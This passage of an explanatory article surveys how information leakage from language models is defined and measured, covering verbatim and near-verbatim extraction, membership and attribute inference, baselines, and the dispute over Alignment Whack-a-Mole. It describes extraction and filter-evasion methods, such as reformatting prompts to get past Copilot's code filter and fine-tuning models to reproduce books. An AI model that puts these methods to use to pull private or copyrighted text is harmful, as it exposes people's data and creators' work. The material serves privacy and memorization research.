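# Defining and measuring information leakage from language models beyond verbatim copying

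## What leakage means and what each definition must specify

Information leakage from a language model is what an observer learns from the model about some protected thing, such as a patient's diagnosis or an unpublished manuscript, beyond what they would learn in a stated comparison case, called the baseline. Much of the research has looked for copied sentences, which are easy to check by counting matches between the model's output and its training text. But a model can also reveal a secret by paraphrasing it, or without mentioning it at all, and researchers have written several other definitions to cover these cases. The same model can count as leaking under one definition but not another, so the claim that a model "does not leak" means little until its author says which definition is in use.

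### How a model produces text

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. A model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, the text a person supplies, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from Lemley and Cooper's *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), "cat" may get a higher probability than "chair" or "moon" after "The dog barked at the". A separate rule, the decoding procedure, then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output, except for variation caused by small differences in hardware and software. Sampling picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can give different text each time.

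The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

P(x₁ … xₙ | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | prompt, x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Small drops in per-token probability make sampling much less likely to reproduce a long passage. If each of 50 tokens has probability 0.99, sampling reproduces the passage on about 60% of runs. At 0.9 per token, that falls to about one run in 200. Greedy decoding reproduces the passage every time in both cases, so two testers who use different decoding methods can report very different amounts of copying from the same model.

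A model has memorized a piece of training text when its weights encode that specific text. The sign of this is a probability distribution so sharply peaked that one continuation dominates. When Lemley and Cooper gave Llama 3.1 70B, which anyone can download from Meta, the words "Mr. and Mrs. Durs", it continued with the text of the first Harry Potter book. Researchers usually can't locate such a passage in the weights, so they study memorization through extraction, which means getting the memorized text out by prompting. In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) reserve "extraction" for cases where the user is trying to get a copy. They use "regurgitation" when the model produces a copy regardless of what the user intended, and "reconstruction" when someone obtains a copy by any means, including means other than ordinary generation. A failed extraction proves much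 less than a successful one, because products like ChatGPT and Claude wrap the model in software that can filter its output, so text encoded in the weights may never reach a user.

The weights stay fixed while the model runs. Everything else it uses arrives as context: instructions, documents, messages and any stored memories about the user. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Disclosure* against confusing memorization with a chatbot's memory feature. A user can open the memory feature and delete an entry, but nobody can delete memorized text from the weights that way.

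### One letter, five leaks

In an invented example, a clinic writes a letter saying that Maria Lind, 41, of Ostby, takes insulin for type 1 diabetes. A language model can reveal her diagnosis or the letter in at least five ways.

| What happens | Where the information comes from | Definition that catches it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A user types the letter's opening words and the model completes it word for word | Weights | Verbatim or near-verbatim extraction |
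| A user asks about Maria, and the model answers that she lives in Ostby and injects insulin because she is diabetic | Weights | Fact disclosure |
| Someone with a copy of the letter measures how probable the model makes it, and concludes that the model trained on it | Weights | Membership inference |
| Someone pastes in Maria's public posts about glucose tablets and a beeping sensor, and the model deduces type 1 diabetes | The posts, plus general medical knowledge | Attribute inference |
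| Maria's assistant, with the letter in its context, orders her a work lunch with carbohydrate counts and an unsweetened drink, and the caterer guesses | Context | A test of what the recipient can infer from the order |

A search for the letter's wording finds only the word-for-word completion. A stranger learns just as much about Maria from the reworded answer, but a filter that blocks the letter's sentences will let that answer through.

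A membership test can still do harm even though the tester already has the letter, depending on what else was in the training data. KC and colleagues point out that anyone who learns that a person's record helped train a model built from hospital data also learns that the person was a patient. Even if Maria's record held only her name and address, a successful test on a diabetes clinic's model would reveal that she was a patient there. But a successful test does not show how much of the record the model could reproduce. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) explain that such a test shows that the model has memorized something about the record, but not what.

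When the model makes its deduction from Maria's posts, it does not use the letter. It could make the same deduction even if the clinic destroyed the letter and the developer proved that no model had ever trained on it.

In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe a case much like the lunch. An assistant books a hotel for a user with diabetes and asks for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast, but never mentions diabetes. To test for such leaks, they have a second model play the recipient and try to guess the secret from only the incoming request and the assistant's reply. They also run the same tasks with the sensitive memories removed, and subtract the correct guesses that the recipient still makes. This test may still be too narrow. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) argue that judges looking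 for a secret stated, reworded or implied in the text miss leaks through response length, formatting and style.

Two broader frameworks each apply to more than one leak in the table. Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one unit of data, here the letter, changes the probability of any result by at most a set factor, plus a small allowance. Applied in training, it limits the three leaks that come from the letter's presence in the training data, but not those involving the posts or the lunch. Quantitative information flow treats a system as a channel from a secret to an output and measures how much the output helps an observer. In principle it can describe all five leaks, but it requires specifying the secret, the observer's beliefs and the channel's probabilities, which is difficult for a large language model.

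### How researchers have sorted leaks

In 2023 Hartmann and colleagues argued that research on the privacy and security of language models had mostly looked at verbatim text. They listed six things a model can memorize: verbatim text, facts, ideas and algorithms, writing styles, properties of the training data as a whole (such as the share of women among the software engineers it describes), and alignment goals (the behavior that developers deliberately train in). They defined memorization roughly as learning with only a little generalization, and acknowledged that nobody has a clear line between the two. The line is hard to draw in one of their examples, where the training data includes the fact that A is a student of B and, elsewhere, the fact that B is a professor at university X. A capable model can answer that A studies at X, though no document contains that fact. The list covers what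 training puts into the weights, so it excludes Maria's lunch order and the deduction from her posts.

*Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) instead sorts incidents by whose data leaks, who sees it and what part the model plays. It then counts how much research went to each type, using 1,322 AI privacy papers from eight leading conferences between 2016 and 2025.

| Incident type | Part the model plays | Who sees the data | Share of papers |
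| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data leaks through regurgitation | Data store | Ordinary users, malicious users, bystanders | 48.4% |
| Chats leak through uninformed consent or a compromised provider | None directly | Bystanders, courts, malicious third parties | 43.6% |
| Chats and context leak through what an agent takes in and puts out | Autonomous agent | Malicious third parties | 2.0% |
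| The model infers an unstated attribute | Inference engine | Malicious users | 5.8% |
| The model gathers scattered public facts about someone | Search engine | Malicious users | 0.2% |

Two of the five types account for 92% of the papers. Maria's lunch and her posts belong to types that together account for under 8%. Mireshghallah and Li call this a misallocation of effort, and they may be right, but the two largest types are broad. Their regurgitation group also includes membership inference, differential privacy and machine unlearning (removing the influence of chosen data from a trained model). The group for leaked chats includes work on encryption and on training without pooling data in one place. The 92% therefore doesn't measure how much research is about copied text, and a count of papers can't show where people are harmed. The sorting looks sound enough, since GPT-4.1, the OpenAI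 model that assigned the types, agreed with a human check on 96% of a 50-paper sample.

The neglect also varies by field. The three smallest types made up 4.4% of the privacy papers at machine learning conferences and 20% at language processing conferences. Work on assistants has since increased, and Huang and colleagues cite several benchmarks from 2026 alone.

### What a definition has to fix

Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in another *SoK*, analyzed the definitions in the privacy literature by writing each one as a game. A challenger trains a model, and an adversary gets some access to it and guesses something confidential. Each definition includes a rule for scoring the guess. For membership inference alone, they found variants whose small differences could substantially change the results. A definition of leakage has to specify what is protected, where it is held, who observes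 and with what access, what the baseline is, and how much gain over the baseline counts.

A definition of leakage may protect a record or a secret, and protecting a record often leaves the secret exposed. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, imagine that Alice texts Bob about her divorce. Deleting Alice's messages from the training data leaves her news in Bob's reply, and deleting the whole conversation leaves it in what Bob has told Charlie. In the same way, a developer who protects the clinic's letter has not protected Maria's diagnosis, which may also be in a pharmacy's files and her sister's email. Brown and colleagues add that a secret comes with a group of people who may know it. Maria's assistant can properly mention insulin to her doctor but not to the caterer.

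Who can fix a leak depends on where the information is held. If it is in the weights, the developer has to retrain or filter. If it is in the context, Maria can delete a memory, or the assistant can keep it out of the order. If it is in the outside world, as with her posts, deleting training data will not help her.

Observers differ in their access to the model. Salem and colleagues call access black-box when the observer can only send inputs and read outputs, white-box when the observer has the weights, and grey-box when it falls in between. Some black-box services return probabilities, while others return only text. A definition may also limit the number of queries.

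What the observer already knows matters at least as much. Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction*. A procedure takes a table of random bits, splits each row into pairs, and publishes only whether the two bits in each pair differ. The published table carries half the information in the original, and anyone who holds a row can check almost without error whether it was in the original, so by a statistical definition the procedure has memorized a great deal. But someone who knows nothing about the rows beforehand cannot guess noticeably more than half the bits of any row, which is what coin-flipping would achieve, so by a definition based on extraction the procedure has leaked nothing. If that same person also has a long list of the real rows mixed with many decoys, they can easily pick out the real ones.

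### The four baselines

Any competent model prompted with "takes insulin for type 1" will write "diabetes", so that completion is not evidence that it leaked anything about Maria. To catch such false alarms, a tester can use the same prompt with matched text that the model never trained on, such as a similar letter about a different patient. If the model does as well on that letter, the apparent leak was a good guess.

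Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* They prompted three models with the 100 tokens preceding real email addresses and phone numbers in the models' training data, across 32 languages. The largest model completed 527 email addresses, about 1% of those tried. But in the successful cases the prompt already overlapped with the address by 90% on average, compared with 50% in the failures. When they kept only prompts with less than half overlap, the success rate fell close to zero. In a related test, the model was given a person's name and rebuilt addresses from the name and common patterns, whether or not it had trained on them. The models had at most 13 billion parameters, small by current standards, so the study is better evidence about a flawed test than about how much the largest models memorize. *A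 Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) describes a similar problem with ordinary prose, where testers can mistake statistically common phrases for memorized ones.

A stricter comparison is a model trained without the record. Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, train many models on random subsets of the data and sort them by whether the subset included a given document x. With M(f, x) for how well model f performs on x, they define

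mem(x) = average of M(f, x) over models trained with x − average of M(f, x) over models trained without x

If the difference is large, including the document caused it. This comes closest to what most people mean when they say a model got something from a document. But measuring it requires training several models for every document, which *A Prior-Aware Metric* calls impractical for production systems. The measurement also describes how a training method behaves on average, and the model a company released may differ.

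Quantitative information flow accounts for what an attacker believed before seeing the output. In the example from *Self-Defense* (2024), an attacker may guess a password because the user chose badly or because the system revealed something about it, and only the second is leakage. The measure compares the attacker's expected success before and after seeing the output. *Self-Defense* divides one by the other, so that 1 means no leakage, while *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) takes the difference. If an attacker's chance of guessing Maria's diagnosis rises from 1% to 60%, the gain is 59 percentage points, or a factor of 60. A rise from 50% to 99% is a similar gain in points, 49, but only a factor of about two. In the limiting case, the attacker gains nothing. Kaplan and colleagues give the example of an attacker who "reconstructs" the Mona Lisa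 from a model, which achieves nothing if every large collection of images contains the painting.

For hazardous knowledge, the usual baseline is a person with every resource except the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial that used this kind of baseline. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, novices attempted biology tasks. The organizers randomly assigned them either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading language models, and blocked language models for the internet-only group at the device and network levels. This baseline is more demanding than prior belief because people in the comparison group can look things up.

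All four can apply to the same sentence and give different results. Suppose a model states that Maria Lind of Ostby has type 1 diabetes, and its training data included both her clinic's letter and a newspaper profile of her from a charity run for diabetes research. A model trained without the letter would say the same thing, so the letter caused no leak. The leak is large when measured against the prior belief of a stranger who had never heard of Maria, because the stranger has learned her diagnosis. It is roughly zero if the stranger has a search engine, because they could have found the profile in a minute. A tester who used a matched letter about a patient no newspaper had covered would probably attribute the disclosure to the clinic's letter, even though the newspaper profile accounts for it.

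### How much gain counts

Raw success rates are a poor guide. Salem and colleagues recommend the adversary's advantage, which rescales success against the baseline:

advantage = (P − G) / (1 − G)

The advantage of an attack is (P − G)/(1 − G), where P is the probability of a correct guess with the model and G is the probability without it. An advantage of 0 means the model added nothing, and 1 means the attack is perfect. Suppose one in a hundred residents of Ostby has type 1 diabetes. Someone who says "no" about everybody is right 99% of the time, so G is 0.99. An attack with 90% accuracy is worse than this guess, even though the figure sounds alarming, and an attack with 99.2% accuracy has an advantage of 0.2. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) compares published attacks and finds that in many cases they do worse than naming the most common value.

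A definition can score an attack on randomly drawn records, on one particular record, or on the record that is easiest to attack. An average over many records can hide leakage about individuals, and unusual records tend to be the most exposed. Maria's letter, for example, may leak more than the average suggests if it mentions her bees and she is the only insulin user in Ostby who keeps them. A membership test might be right about half the time across all of a clinic's patients, which is no better than chance, and still be reliable for a handful of them. For this reason, many researchers fix a low false-positive rate, which is how often the test reports a leak when there is none, and count how many real leaks it still finds.

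## Testing for verbatim and near-verbatim copying

A copying test gives a model the opening of a passage from its training data and checks whether the model produces the rest. The result depends on how long the passage is, how each token is chosen from the model's predictions, and how many tries the model gets. The result also means little unless the tester runs the same procedure on text the model never saw, and many published tests omit this comparison.

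### The procedure in order

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can reproduce letters from Maria Lind's clinic.

1. Choose the candidates, meaning the passages to test. Here they are letters that the developer used in training, or may have used.
2. Cut each candidate into a prefix, which goes into the prompt, and a suffix, which the model has to produce. The usual choice is 50 tokens for each. Fifty tokens of English come to about 37 words.
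3. Fix the decoding procedure. Many studies use greedy decoding. Others use top-k sampling with k = 40, which picks at random among the 40 most probable tokens at each step, in proportion to their probabilities.
4. Fix the tolerance, which is the number of tokens that may differ before an output stops counting as a copy. A tolerance of zero accepts only verbatim copies.
5. Score each candidate, either with a yes or no or with the probability that the model produces the suffix.
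6. Score matched texts that the model never saw in exactly the same way. Letters that the clinic wrote after the model's training data ends would do.
7. Claim memorization only for candidates that score higher than the unseen texts can explain.

The tester has to settle the first four steps and the false-positive rate they will accept before looking at any scores. Otherwise, they can adjust the settings until they get the result they want.

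### From yes or no to a probability

The most common version of the test is discoverable extraction. *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Tiwari and Suh, 2024) quotes the definition from earlier work by Carlini and colleagues. A string s is extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contains some k-token string p followed directly by s, and the model produces s when prompted with p under greedy decoding. The test takes little compute because each candidate string needs only one run. The tester reports the share of candidates that the model reproduced word for word.

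Greedy decoding can miss a passage that the model often produces under sampling. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. They prompted Llama 1 13B, an early Meta model, with a prefix from *The Great Gatsby*. Greedy decoding produced a slightly altered continuation, which counts as a failure under discoverable extraction. Top-k sampling from the same model produced Fitzgerald's exact words about one time in seven.

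Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed a probabilistic version in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*. A suffix's score, p, is the probability that the model generates all of it after the prefix, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities under the chosen decoding procedure. With top-k sampling at k = 40, p is zero if any token of the original suffix is outside the model's 40 most likely next tokens. The tester can find p without sampling by feeding the model the whole original passage and reading off the probability it assigned to each true next token, which takes one pass through the model. If a commercial service doesn't reveal those probabilities, the tester has to sample many outputs and count how many reproduce the suffix.

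The chance of getting the suffix at least once in n independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the *Gatsby* passage, p is 0.1431. Ten tries give a 79% chance of at least one exact copy, and 20 tries give 95%. The number of tries grows quickly as p falls:

| Probability on each try | Tries needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1431 | 20 |
| 0.001 | About 3,000 |
| 0.00003 | About 100,000 |
| 10⁻²¹ | About 3 × 10²¹ |

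Tiwari and Suh found that the single-try figure understates the risk in the Llama and OPT model families by a factor of up to 2.14 when an attacker prompts 30 times per passage. Most of the sampling methods they tested extracted more text than greedy decoding after 3 to 20 tries. Larger models and longer prefixes extract more text on average, but 30% to 42% of individual passages were easier to extract from a smaller model or with a shorter prefix. A low average rate therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular passage, such as Maria's letter, is hard to extract.

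### Allowing small differences

A model that changes one comma in a 50-token passage has still copied it. Tests for near-verbatim extraction therefore count an output as a copy if its distance from the original is within a set tolerance. Hamming distance is the number of positions where two texts have different tokens. Levenshtein distance is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Levenshtein distance is usually better for prose, because a model that drops one early token shifts every later token by one place, and Hamming distance then counts almost all of them as mismatches.

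The near-verbatim score is the total probability of all continuations within the tolerance. In the *Gatsby* example, three close continuations have probabilities of 0.1477, 0.1431 and 0.0671, so the score is at least 0.3579. An attacker who accepts any of them needs seven tries for a 95% chance of getting one, down from 20.

Computing the full sum is impractical because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion texts differ from a given 50-token passage in at most two positions. Sampling also takes a lot of computation, with about 100,000 samples needed to estimate a score near 0.001 accurately. Cooper and colleagues instead use beam search, which keeps only the most probable partial continuations at each step (20 in their setup) and extends each of them. Adding up the probabilities of the final continuations within the tolerance gives a lower bound on the score and takes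 about as much computation as 20 samples. For OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, this method extracted 2.57% of Wikipedia passages, compared with 1.42% for exact copies. Some passages with an exact score of zero had a near-verbatim score above 0.85.

Tiwari and Suh's results are compatible with this finding, although they seem to show the opposite. They tested four-token names of people, places and organizations, and in 85% to 95% of cases a version with wrong tokens was no easier to extract than the exact name. But they compared the exact name with the wrong versions, whereas the near-verbatim score adds the two together, so allowing wrong tokens can never lower it. Names also behave differently from prose, because a model that gets the start of a name wrong is unlikely to get the end right. Allowing errors may even be harmful for a record like Maria's, because "Maria Lund"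 differs by only one letter and could be somebody else.

### Comparing with text the model never saw

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, turn the comparison with unseen text into a formal rule, a conformal test. Their main example again uses OLMo 2 32B. The candidates are 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated 2021 to 2023, which were in the training data. The controls are 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024, after the training data ends. The test works like this:

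1. Choose an acceptable false-positive rate α, such as 0.1%.
2. Score all N controls and rank them from highest to lowest.
3. Multiply α by N + 1 and round down to get K. Here 0.001 × 5,001 gives K = 5.
4. Take the Kth highest control score as the threshold. For 50-token suffixes, the fifth highest score was about 0.000009.
5. Score each candidate in the same way, and claim memorization only if its score is strictly above the threshold.

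If a candidate were an unseen passage drawn in the same way as the controls, its score would be equally likely to land in any of the 5,001 places in the combined ranking. Only the top five places beat the threshold, so the chance of a false claim is at most 5 in 5,001, just under 0.1%. This bound doesn't depend on how the model works or how the scores are distributed.

The test needs controls that are comparable to the candidates. If the controls cover more obscure subjects, the threshold will be too low and the test will flag ordinary predictable sentences as memorized. If some controls were in the training data, the threshold will be too high and the test will miss memorized passages. The false-alarm rate of about 1 in 1,000 applies to each candidate separately, so a tester who runs 5,000 unseen passages should expect about five false alarms. A candidate that isn't flagged may still be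 memorized, since another prompt might bring it out.

With greedy decoding the score is only yes or no, so there is no threshold to adjust, but the comparison is still informative:

| Suffix length | Training passages reproduced | False-positive floor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

At 10 tokens, the floor is about 24% of the apparent extraction rate. A tester who looked only at training passages would have called all of it memorization. The comparison can't tell them which passages are the false ones. At 50 tokens the floor comes from a single control out of 5,000, and that one turned out to be contaminated by training text. (One in 5,000 is 0.02%. The floor is 0.04% because the test adds the candidate to both counts, giving 2 in 5,001.)

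Scoring suffixes by probability gives more evidence of memorization with 50-token suffixes than with 10-token ones, even though greedy decoding found ten times as much copying with the 10-token suffixes. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a 10-token suffix needs a score above 0.95 to count as memorized, because many unseen 10-token suffixes are easy to predict. A 50-token suffix needs a score above only 0.000009. After Cooper and colleagues subtract the false-positive rate, 1.06% of the training passages count as memorized with 10-token suffixes and 2.64% with 50-token ones.

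This matters for private data, which is often short. A rule that excludes everything under 50 tokens would exclude every phone number. A matched comparison works better for phone numbers, because the threshold of 0.95 applies only to Wikipedia prose. Unseen phone numbers are very hard to guess, so using them as controls would set a far lower threshold, which a memorized number could exceed. Maria's diagnosis is harder to test, because "diabetes" after "type 1" will never stand out from the controls, whether or not the model memorized it.

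### One book, two percentages

The conformal test needs a population to sample from, which a single book doesn't provide. For single books, Cooper and colleagues use a later book by the same author as the control. They compared Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* (2003), which was in the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, with his *The Secret of Secrets* (2025), published after the model's training cutoff. They slid a window of 50 prefix and 50 suffix tokens along each book and scored every suffix. They used the highest score from the new book as the threshold for the old one.

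New books quote old ones, so the researchers first removed such quotations from the control books. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which appeared many times in the model's training data. After this step, the thresholds for four pairs of books ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. A 50-token passage reaches 10⁻²¹ if its tokens have an average probability of about 0.38, which is quite high for new prose. No passage in Brown's new novel had a probability above 10⁻²¹.

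By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B has memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Much of that text would never appear in practice. If a model has a 10⁻²¹ chance of producing a passage on each try, then at a thousand tries a second it would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95% chance of producing it at least once. Cooper and colleagues therefore call a passage extractably memorized only if it passes the threshold and the model also has a high probability of producing it within a realistic number of tries. With a limit of 100,000 tries and a required probability of 95%, 12.3% of the book is extractably memorized verbatim, or 18.7% if up to five token edits are allowed.

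The 68.5% figure measures what training left in the weights. It is relevant to a publisher who wants to know whether the model encodes the book, and it bears on whether the weights are legally a copy. The 12.3% and 18.7% figures measure what someone could extract with this method and this much effort, which is what a privacy officer worried about strangers would need to know. Giving the publisher the 12.3% figure would understate what the model holds, while citing 68.5% as the amount users can read would overstate that amount more than threefold.

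Neither figure is fixed. The budget of 100,000 tries is an illustration, and a better prompt could raise the extractable share. The 68.5% rests on the single highest score in one control book, so it has no false-positive rate attached. Raising the thresholds 100,000-fold is a reasonable check on that:

| Book | Memorized at its own threshold | Memorized at a threshold 100,000 times higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
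| *The Da Vinci Code* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 31.3% | 28.4% |

Most of the memorized text survives, so a slightly unlucky choice of control can't explain the result. The fourth book, Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct*, had only one window above its threshold, which is negligible. It was in the training data like the others, so including a book in the training data doesn't guarantee that the model memorizes it.

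### Prompts that contain the answer

A test can also fail because the prompt reveals the text. In the simplest case, the tester asks the model to repeat a passage. Cooper and colleagues tried this on the chat version of OLMo 2 32B with 3,000 training passages and 3,000 unseen ones. The model repeated 70.1% of the training passages exactly and 70.6% of the unseen ones. The matched comparison detects this problem without a special rule against such prompts, because the unseen passages score as high as the training passages, so no training passage passes the test.

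Other prompts reveal the target text less obviously. One published method searches for an odd string of tokens that makes a model produce a target sentence, and counts the sentence as memorized if the string is shorter than the sentence. With a slightly relaxed criterion for success, Cooper and colleagues got Llama 2 13B to produce both hockey player Wayne Gretzky's famous line about missing all the shots you don't take and a remark that basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained. The string for Brunson's 23-token remark was 22 tokens long and contained several of the remark's words. This method therefore can't show that the model memorized Gretzky's line, although it may well have.

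### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

The best-known recent dispute over copying concerns both short matches and revealing prompts. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 (trained the finished models a little further on new examples) to expand plot summaries into full prose. They then tested the models on 81 copyrighted books kept out of the fine-tuning. They report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, with the longest unbroken copy over 460 words, and that fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led the models to reproduce text by more than 30 other authors.

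The percentages measure book memorization coverage, the share of a book's words that the fine-tuned model reproduced in runs of five or more consecutive words. The researchers cut each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words. GPT-4o summarized each excerpt at half its length, keeping the order of the sentences, and the fine-tuned model wrote 100 versions from each summary. A word counted as covered if a matching run in any version included it, even if the match came from elsewhere in the book. Before counting matches, the researchers removed five-word runs that were already in the prompt.

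*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) accepts the long copies as genuine extraction but rejects the coverage figures. Those figures count matches as short as five words, far below the norm of about 37, and a phrase like "two cups on the table" proves nothing about training data. Each model also wrote about 100 times the length of each book, so it had many chances to produce such phrases. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no output copied more than 20 words in a row from the excerpt it was meant to expand.

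Cooper also objects that the summaries can supply wording from the original. In an invented example, a summary mentions that Frodo and his companion Sam decided one night to go down to the marsh. A model that writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" has matched eight words of the original using little more than the prompt. The filter removes nothing, because no five of those words appear in a row in the summary.

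An obvious check is to run the whole procedure on novels published after the models were trained, but Liu and colleagues didn't do this. They fine-tuned the models on synthetic stories to see whether the task alone produced high coverage, and described the result as "near-zero extraction". But GPT-4o scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale* in this control. Cooper points out that it is inconsistent to call this score near zero if a headline would report it as a fifth of a book.

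The closest thing to a reply is a later version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which adds three checks, including a breakdown of coverage by match length. When the models had trained on Murakami and the test books were by other authors, average coverage was 48.5%. Of the covered words, 76.6% were in matches of five to nine words, 6.1% in matches of 20 to 49 words, and 5.6% in matches of 50 words or more. By that breakdown, somewhere between 3% and 6% of an average book would meet the 37-word norm. The share was much higher for a few books. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 43.6% of *The Hunger Games* in matches of more than 50 words.

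To estimate how much coverage is coincidental, Liu and colleagues scored the outputs for one book against an unrelated book. Coverage averaged 11.1%, well below 48.5%, so stock phrases are unlikely to explain most of the 48.5%. This check doesn't address Cooper's point about the summaries, because a summary of one novel reveals nothing about the wording of another.

The remaining check does look at the summaries. Across 73,170 pairs of excerpt and model, the overlap between summary and excerpt had almost no correlation with the longest match the model produced. This is decent evidence that the summaries don't drive the long copies, a point Cooper never disputed, but not much evidence about the five-word matches that make up most of the coverage. Only a test on unseen novels would settle whether the summaries drive those, and the later version still doesn't include one.

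So the 85–90% shouldn't be used as the share of a book that a model has memorized. The long matches are good evidence of heavy copying from some popular books, and Cooper agrees that fine-tuning could plausibly reveal a great deal more. But a user would learn very little from the outputs, because they would already need a copy of the book to write the summaries and then to pick the matching fragments out of the other text and put them in order. Cooper also estimates that the GPT-4o outputs alone cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 per book.

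### What a model tends to reproduce

All of these tests are designed to make a model copy. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, measure how often copying happens when nobody is trying to cause it, which they call the model's propensity, as opposed to its capability. They tested three open models (Comma, its Danish-English descendant DFM Decoder, and OLMo 3 32B). They sampled about 10,000 outputs for each kind of prompt, searched the model's whole training corpus for each output, and counted the outputs that shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with it.

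| Prompt | Outputs with a match of 50 tokens or more |
| --- | --- |
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| An unseen sentence on a subject close to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| Nothing | 1.9–41.4% |

They summarize the comparison in a score. If a is the rate of copying with ordinary prompts and b the rate under attack, then

propensity = a / (a + b)

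A score of 0.5 means the model copies equally often in both cases. OLMo 3 copied in 41.4% of outputs with no prompt and 9.0% under attack, so its score is 41.4 / 50.4, or 0.82. With everyday sentences and the related unseen ones, scores for the three models ranged from 0.035 to 0.22. Because the score is a ratio, a model that copies constantly can have the same score as one that hardly ever copies, so Barmina and colleagues also report both rates.

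The 41.4% is less alarming than it looks. Of 100 long matches inspected in OLMo 3's unprompted output, 72 were coding exercises or other code, and Comma mostly produced licenses, code and page templates. But duplicated boilerplate doesn't explain all the copying. Even for text that occurs only once in the corpus, Comma copied slightly more often without a prompt (6.6%) than under attack (5.1%).

They also found that when they prompted with the start of a training document, the model produced that document's true continuation in only 1.0% to 2.2% of outputs. Most of the long matches came from other documents. Discoverable extraction, the standard attack, would have missed these because it checks only for the expected suffix. If a tester prompts with the opening of Maria's letter and gets a different patient's letter, the test records no leak.

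These were all base models, without the further training that turns a model into a chatbot, and that training could change the results in either direction. Liu and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 405B. Coverage reached 92% in the base model but was 10.5% to 24.5% in the chat version, not far above their estimate for coincidence. Fine-tuning the chat version on Murakami raised coverage to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Coverage is a poor measure of how much of a book is in the weights, but they applied it to every version, and a change that large suggests that the chat training had suppressed the copying without removing the text.

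## Testing for paraphrased text and disclosed facts

A model can reveal the contents of a training document in different words, which a search for matching text will miss. In 2022, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues showed in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models* that a little rewording is enough to evade such a search. They built a filter, MemFree, that checks each token before the model adds it. If the token would complete a ten-token run that occurs at least ten times in the training data, the filter blocks it and the model picks another.

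With the filter on, the outputs of the open model GPT-Neo became less like the originals on average. But a reader would still call some of them copies, because the model had changed only about one token in ten, by misspelling a word, moving a comma or writing "&" for "and". Lemley and Cooper describe how a model can put high probability on many near-identical versions of a passage at once. This may explain the result, since blocking one version leaves the others.

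Changing the format of the prompt also produced memorized text that exact-match filters would miss. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, had a filter that blocked suggestions matching roughly 150 characters of public code, and it would not complete a famous function from the video game Quake. When the researchers put a comment sign at the start of each line, or gave the variables French names, Copilot wrote the function out. They also gave GPT-3 and Google's PaLM the beginnings of well-known speeches, licenses and song lyrics in capitals, in lower case or with doubled spaces. The models often continued the memorized text in the same format, though least often in capitals, and a filter looking for exact matches would let that text through.

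Ippolito and colleagues tried a looser definition of memorization, based on a score for overlapping words, and found up to twice as many memorized passages as with exact matching. But they chose the cutoff score by looking at examples, and warned that people might disagree with some of the resulting classifications.

### Five ways to measure similarity

Suppose a novel in the training data contains this sentence: "At dawn Tess rowed the stolen boat to the lighthouse, where her brother was burning their father's letters." It has 18 words, 14 runs of five consecutive words, one named character and three events (someone takes a boat, crosses the water to a tower, and finds a sibling burning a parent's papers). Here are five possible outputs.

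| Output | Word edits from the original | Five-word runs kept | Events kept | Name kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same sentence in capitals | 18 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| "At daybreak Tess rowed the stolen skiff to the lighthouse, where her brother was burning their father's papers." | 3 | 6 | 3 | Yes |
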